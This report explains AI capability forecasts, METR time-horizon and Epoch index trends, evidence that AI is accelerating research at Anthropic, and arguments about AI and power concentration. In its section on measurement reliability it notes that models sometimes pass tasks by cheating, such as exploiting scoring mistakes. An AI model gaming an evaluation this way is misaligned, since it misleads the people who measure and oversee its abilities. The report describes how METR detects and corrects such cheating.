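# AI capability forecasts for 2027 to 2031 and what they imply for the distribution of power

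## What do the forecasts claim, and why would speed matter for power?

An AI capability forecast, often called a "timeline", is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do a stated kind of work, such as writing all of a company's software or matching top experts in every field. Company executives, academics and specialist forecasting groups publish these estimates, with dates ranging from this year into the next century.

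The forecasts that cause the most concern are among the earliest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, expect that AI that can replace the whole human research staff of a leading AI company will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI able to replace the research staff will arrive in 2027 at a little below 50%. Many academics have given dates decades later.

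Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about AI. The rest comes from how forecasters define the event, which number they report and what they assume about policy.

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Forecasters draw the line in different places, so a date for AGI means little without a definition. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or test. In its AGI forecasts, the AI Futures Project means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two months after Brockman's remark, its forecasters still placed that in the future. Brockman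 and the forecasters could agree on every test result for Astra and still give different dates for AGI, because they mean different milestones.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), suggests that forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. For the full automation of all human occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

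The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the word AGI for this reason and uses narrower milestones. The right-hand column below lists the tests it wrote for its December 2025 model. Each test is written as if the AI system arrived in the present day.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone keeps the work going as fast as human coders without AI would |
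| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI | The AI passes the AC test and, with 1% of the computing power, picks and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
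| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI's margin over the best humans is twice their margin over the median professional |

An Automated Coder builds what somebody else has decided to build. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also decides which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. Unlike TED-AI, it may still be poor at law or medicine. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow soon after SAR, since a company could set its automated researchers to work on building it. The 2025 model leaves the pace more uncertain. In some of its simulations superintelligence follows SAR within months, and in others progress stalls until the company has more computing power.

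All four milestones describe what AI can do, so a company could reach any of them before anyone lost a job. For example, a system can qualify as TED-AI without being able to do 95% of remote jobs all at once. It only has to be able to do any tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power, so the milestone could arrive while the United States still lacked the hardware to replace most of its office workers. Both the date of the capability and the date of its effects matter for the distribution of power.

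Models of AI progress also need a scale on which to compare systems from different years. The usual one is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Effective compute accounts for both the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods ten times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 10^27 in last year's terms, because a model about as capable would have taken 10^27 operations last year. This comparison requires a test of capability, so in its August 2026 update the AI Futures Project switched its default display to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective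 compute adds the same number of ECI points, and it put the frontier at 161 points, rising by about 15 a year.

### Median, most likely year and range

Forecasters spread their probability over many years and report a summary, such as the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year.

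A hypothetical forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 47% spread over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative chance is only 45% by the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but might arrive many decades from now.

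The distinction between a most likely year and a median caused confusion over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, was 2028 at publication, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group published new results nine months later, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers compared them with the old most likely year, which made the group's change of mind look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

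A median alone also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The middle 80% of his forecast covered nearly 58 years, about 53 of them after the median. By April 2026 the median had moved up to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

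### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The AI Futures Project adopted this condition as a general rule in August 2026, after noticing that its members' assumptions differed. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate restraint such as government intervention or an agreement among companies to pause. The group's model still accounts for limits on chip production, investment and energy.

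So a conditional forecast is a different thing from a prediction of what will happen. To get from one to the other, a reader has to add a view about politics. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody holds back and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

The same person can then truthfully say that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is likely in 2027 without a slowdown and that, once the chance of a slowdown is included, it will probably not arrive that year. These numbers are invented, but the issue matters in practice because Lifland and colleagues publish their forecast together with a call to pause or pace frontier development. If companies took that advice and 2027 passed without a SAR, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

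### Power, and who might gain or lose it

Power means control over who gets resources, who makes and enforces the rules, and who can use force. It becomes more concentrated when a growing share of that control passes to fewer people. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how power is distributed today. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of it. Power is already far from evenly spread, since more than two billion people live in electoral democracies while almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections.

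The companies that build the most capable AI and their suppliers are the obvious candidates to gain. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* names chip makers and data centre owners alongside model developers, and warns that others, particularly the European Union, could lose economic security and sovereignty. The countries likely to gain are therefore those that host the developers and the hardware.

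Heads of government could gain power too. Large projects have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with a large AI workforce needs fewer people to cooperate in running a ministry or, in the worst case, staging a coup. Companies and governments may also gain power at each other's expense. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

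Citizens have the most to lose, largely for economic reasons. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Governments tax that labour, which gives even selfish ones a reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. Workers can also strike. If AI did most of the work, both kinds of leverage would weaken. Wages might rise instead, at least for a time, if the tasks that only humans can do became the bottleneck in the economy. People might even become much richer while losing political influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* forecasts that if AI remains under human control, power will end up with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, who will be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial".

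### The argument in five steps

None of this yet explains why the speed of progress should matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could compress decades of technological development into years or months, and that societies would then face a rapid run of decisions that are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours adds an account of how one developer could pull away from the rest. Put together, the case runs like this:

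1. AI capabilities grow fast. Systems reach the research milestones within a few years. This fails if current methods reach a ceiling, or if chips, money or data run short.
2. AI speeds up AI research. Better systems help to build still better ones, and progress may accelerate into an intelligence explosion. It may also fizzle, if new ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI becomes better at finding them.
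3. The leader's advantage becomes large. The first company or country to automate its research pulls ahead of the others. This fails if rivals start their own acceleration soon afterwards, or copy or steal what the leader has.
4. The advantage turns into real-world power. The leader uses its AI to earn money, influence governments or control armed force. This fails if customers and armies adopt AI slowly, or if would-be rulers do not trust the AI to obey them.
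5. Institutions respond too late. Legislatures, courts, regulators and voters work on a timetable of months and years, and the decisive changes are over before they act. This fails if existing law is already adequate, or if people with power today see the danger in time and defend their position.

Speed matters most in the third and fifth steps. Its effect on the leader's advantage is partly arithmetic. If a follower always trails the leader by six months, the gap between them is 7.5 ECI points when progress runs at 15 points a year, and 75 points when it runs ten times as fast. For scale, the AI Futures Project finds that the leading developer's annual revenue has so far grown about tenfold with every 15 points. Faster progress could therefore make an otherwise minor delay decisive, provided that the follower does not catch up in the meantime.

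Even some people who expect very fast progress doubt that any one developer will get far ahead of the others. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that no single company was likely to have as long a lead as the fictional leader in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

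Each of the five steps can fail even if the others hold, so each needs its own evidence, and confidence in all five together should be lower than confidence in any one. As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%. Proof that AI is improving quickly would therefore not settle how it will affect the distribution of power.

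Power could also become concentrated without this chain. Automation over thirty years, with no intelligence explosion and no dominant company, could still move income from workers to the owners of capital. Institutions would have far longer to respond, which is why the forecast dates matter so much to this argument.

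## What do measured trends show, and where do they lead if they continue?

The argument about power starts from the claim that AI capabilities are growing fast, which researchers have two main ways to check. METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that the model completes with a given success rate. The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Both measures have risen faster since early 2024 than they did before. If the time horizon keeps doubling at one of its measured rates, it will grow from about 12 hours in February 2026 to a full working year between late 2027 and early 2030. It is much harder to predict what an AI system with a one-year horizon could do in an ordinary job.

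### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method because benchmark scores alone reveal little about real-world ability. It has four steps:

1. METR times human experts. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has tried the task or succeeded at it, a researcher estimates the length.
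2. METR runs the models. Each model attempts each task alone, typically six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve for each model that gives the chance of success at every task length. The curve slopes downwards, since models fail more often on longer tasks.
4. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as examples.

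In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the curve. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance *p* that a model completes a task of length *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β is the steepness of the curve. For 80% success the formula gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. With a shallower curve, at a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the longest measured horizon in March 2026, was close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

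A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some 12-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

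### How fast the horizon has grown

Since 2019, the longest 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days, according to METR. The original set of 170 tasks gave the same figure, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days, but METR gives no interval.

The choice of tasks affects these figures. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The new set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster.

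On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and exaggerated the strongest models' horizons. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had also tended to understate weak models' horizons, so the doubling times from January are probably slightly too short.

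The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra's January forecast for the year already looked too low by March. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its time horizon page and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

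In November, METR published a new round of evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new round includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

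### Extending the trend to a month and a year of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time it needs to reach a target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. From 12 hours, the first is 3.8 doublings away and the second 7.4. Counting from the start of February 2026, the dates are:

| Trend | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
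|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The range around each date is wide. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 puts the date for a work-year horizon between April 2028 and May 2029. The starting point is also uncertain. On the same trend, the date would be November 2027 if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, and February 2029 if it was 5.3 hours.

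These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate, it needs 3.3 more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach a work-year. That moves the date to December 2029 on the trend since 2023 and to November 2031 on the trend since 2019.

By the start of December 2026, the three trends already imply 50% horizons of about 35, 60 and 130 hours. Measurements on the January set of tasks could not show which trend is right, because all three horizons are far above 16 hours.

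METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would eventually bring, but the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so a good fit cannot rule out a later slowdown. Growth could also speed up, particularly if AI is already contributing to the roughly twofold acceleration estimated in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

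### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The ECI is broader, since Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and on a benchmark that is hard for today's models, older ones usually get almost nothing right. Epoch AI therefore links benchmarks using models that were tested on more than one. Suppose models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C were both tested on a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be placed on the same scale without having a benchmark in common.

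Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistics behind the index. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The calculation finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. It uses no release dates, so nothing in the method forces newer models to come out ahead.

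Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. According to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI estimates that the pace of progress was about 8.2 points a year until early 2024 and has been about 15.5 points a year since then. At the newer rate, one year adds a little over three quarters of the difference between those two models.

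Combining many benchmarks into one number only makes sense if they measure something in common. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For pairs of benchmarks from different categories, the median was still 0.68.

An ECI score has no human equivalent, so extending the line to "a year of work" requires first converting points into hours. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same size everywhere on the scale, but one more ECI point might be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. If Lewis is right, the jump from 8.2 to 15.5 points a year does not show that AI progress has nearly doubled in speed.

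The time horizon has the same problem, and Nguyen and Fithian found a clear case of it in METR's data. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AI than the shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, so some of the growth since then came from this easier range.

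The easy part of the scale does not explain the most recent growth, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling roughly every 100 days, all on the harder part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

### How reliable are the measurements?

The evidence is thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for the extrapolation. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. No task in the set takes more than 30 hours, and a work-year is over 60 times that.

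For the other 26 long tasks, METR relies on estimates of their length. On other tasks with measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size probably make the best models look better than they are, because the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to have been overestimated. METR thinks correcting for this could lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

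A different flaw in the human times has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who fail a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. An error that grows with task length could distort that rate. This might have happened if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

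The shape of the fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's few failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

Some of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen the solutions in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks, including one that the previous model, Opus 4.5, failed every time and Opus 4.6 passed every time. METR thinks the high scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at tasks of this type, but the estimate still depends heavily on a few tasks.

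Models sometimes pass a task by cheating, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. METR searches the attempts for cheating using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. METR has also rewritten or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any undetected cheating still counts as success and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

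Most of these problems change the horizon by a factor of two or less. A factor of two is one doubling, so it moves the date when the horizon reaches a work-year by four to seven months on the two longer trends. The dates depend much more on whether the growth rate holds, and their meaning depends on whether success at METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

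METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work because they come with full instructions and a clear definition of success, and a computer can usually check the result. AI companies can train models most easily on this kind of task, which helps explain the rapid gains in coding and mathematics. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

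Data from inside AI companies suggests the gap is large. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company data with METR-style horizons at 80% success. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons estimated from ECI scores instead of METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

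A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 22 months at the rate since 2023, but would not change the trend. Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to real work at any date. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish whether it is widening.

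METR's November evaluations included tasks that require judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, Newsroom America reports.

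Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, especially if the failures are expensive or hard to spot. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Even if the growth rate is similar, the 99% horizon could still be extremely short. For a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% and a β of 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. This figure is only illustrative, because the curves fit poorly for very short tasks.

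METR rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs. It says that its human times are closer to those of a new employee or outside contractor than to those of somebody who knows the project well, so an experienced employee might finish an "eight-hour" task much sooner. Horizons differ between fields, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no automatic test can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that supporters of short timelines nevertheless often present METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

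Nobody has established what time horizon would be long enough to automate a job. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Anyone who uses the trend to forecast automation therefore has to choose a cut-off by judgement. Choosing a work-year instead of a work-month delays the forecast date by 15 months at the rate since 2023, and by 23 months at the rate since 2019.

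## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A company can improve its models faster by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. Researchers also need evidence from inside the companies. The most detailed public evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Figures from other trials and surveys range from a small slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because the studies measure different things.

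### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team's work amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. The commentator Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

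The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The unreleased models affect this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7, which excluded the most recent of them. Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

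The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Lewis's objection that points on a capability scale may not be equal in size.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers whether Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or whether its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

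METR based its overall judgement of "about twice as fast" on AECI and other evidence, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result, and METR is unsure how far it extends to broader real-world ability.

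METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is much less sure of this. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, AI has increased it by 0.8 times the old rate and everything else has increased it by 0.2 times.

The 80% refers to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's statement that human research produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

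For now, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

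The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. The public version includes the AECI estimate and how much it varies between analyses. It omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, as METR's Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra did not work on the report or read the unredacted version. The public version also doesn't show how much AI speeds up each stage of model training, such as the first stage compared with later ones. The 80% is therefore a judgement by people who saw good evidence that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders cannot test it.

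METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

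Anthropic was less sure how much AI was speeding up progress in the private version of its August 2026 risk report than in the public one. Brinsa reports that the public version credited AI with a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

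METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could not have reached that view from the August wording, because "not yet" means only that the company had not crossed the threshold and doesn't show how close it was.

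### Why faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. A large uplift for researchers can produce a small one for the company, because research also needs experiments, which take time on chips. Suppose a researcher spends two days coding an experiment that then runs for a week. If AI cuts the coding to half a day, that step is four times as fast, but the whole experiment takes 7.5 days instead of 9, which is only 1.2 times as fast. The researcher could use the spare time to start more experiments, but only if the company has the chips to run them.

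Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. The calculation has two steps.

The first step goes from overall progress to software. Since effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the overall speed-up is

overall speed-up = s × software speed-up + (1 − s)

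where *s* is the share of earlier growth that came from software. If software supplied half of it, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step goes from software to researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that

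software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, researchers must do four times as much work to double software progress and nine times as much to triple it. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling overall progress takes about four to nine times as much work.

The same formulas also work in the other direction, from labour uplift to overall progress:

| Labour uplift | Software speed-up | Overall, if software supplied half of earlier growth | Overall, if it supplied two-thirds |
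|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

These figures describe the start of an acceleration. Keeping up the faster pace is harder, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work. Anthropic cannot hire people much faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing. Cotra puts the uplift Anthropic needs today at about ten, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

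In a staff note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa guessed that Anthropic's overall research uplift would reach a factor of two when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Kwa's figure is lower than Cotra's, probably because his covers research output, whereas Cotra also counts growth in training compute, which AI has not accelerated.

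AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments, even if nobody worked faster. Halving the number of experiments needed for the same result would have roughly the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. In Cotra's model, that alone would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast.

### Did AI or extra computing power cause the acceleration?

Cotra's estimate assumes that Anthropic's researchers did not get an unusual amount of extra computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions this. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since their extra ideas would otherwise go untested. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so doubling both inputs doubles progress,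 while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because that finding concerns the compute used to train finished models, not the compute used to test ideas along the way. But it does affect what the acceleration shows about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting a limit on compute. On the strictest view of bottlenecks, the scarcer input sets the pace, so extra labour could not have had this effect. Davidson's argument assumes that only labour accelerated. If research compute did too, the doubling is weaker evidence that labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

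How much credit AI deserves also depends on what would have happened without it. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, and AI's share of the credit would be well above 50%. Tadepalli's lower figure is more useful for estimating what would happen if the supply of chips stopped keeping up.

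### Trials with developers and researchers

METR has also run randomised trials, which isolate the effect of AI better than company data but cover much less of the research process. In the first, in 2025, METR randomly assigned whether experienced software developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts expected a cut of 38–39%. Instead, the developers took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The trial is good evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025. It provides little evidence about the systems that Anthropic's staff use now, but it is a reason not to trust people's impressions of their own speed.

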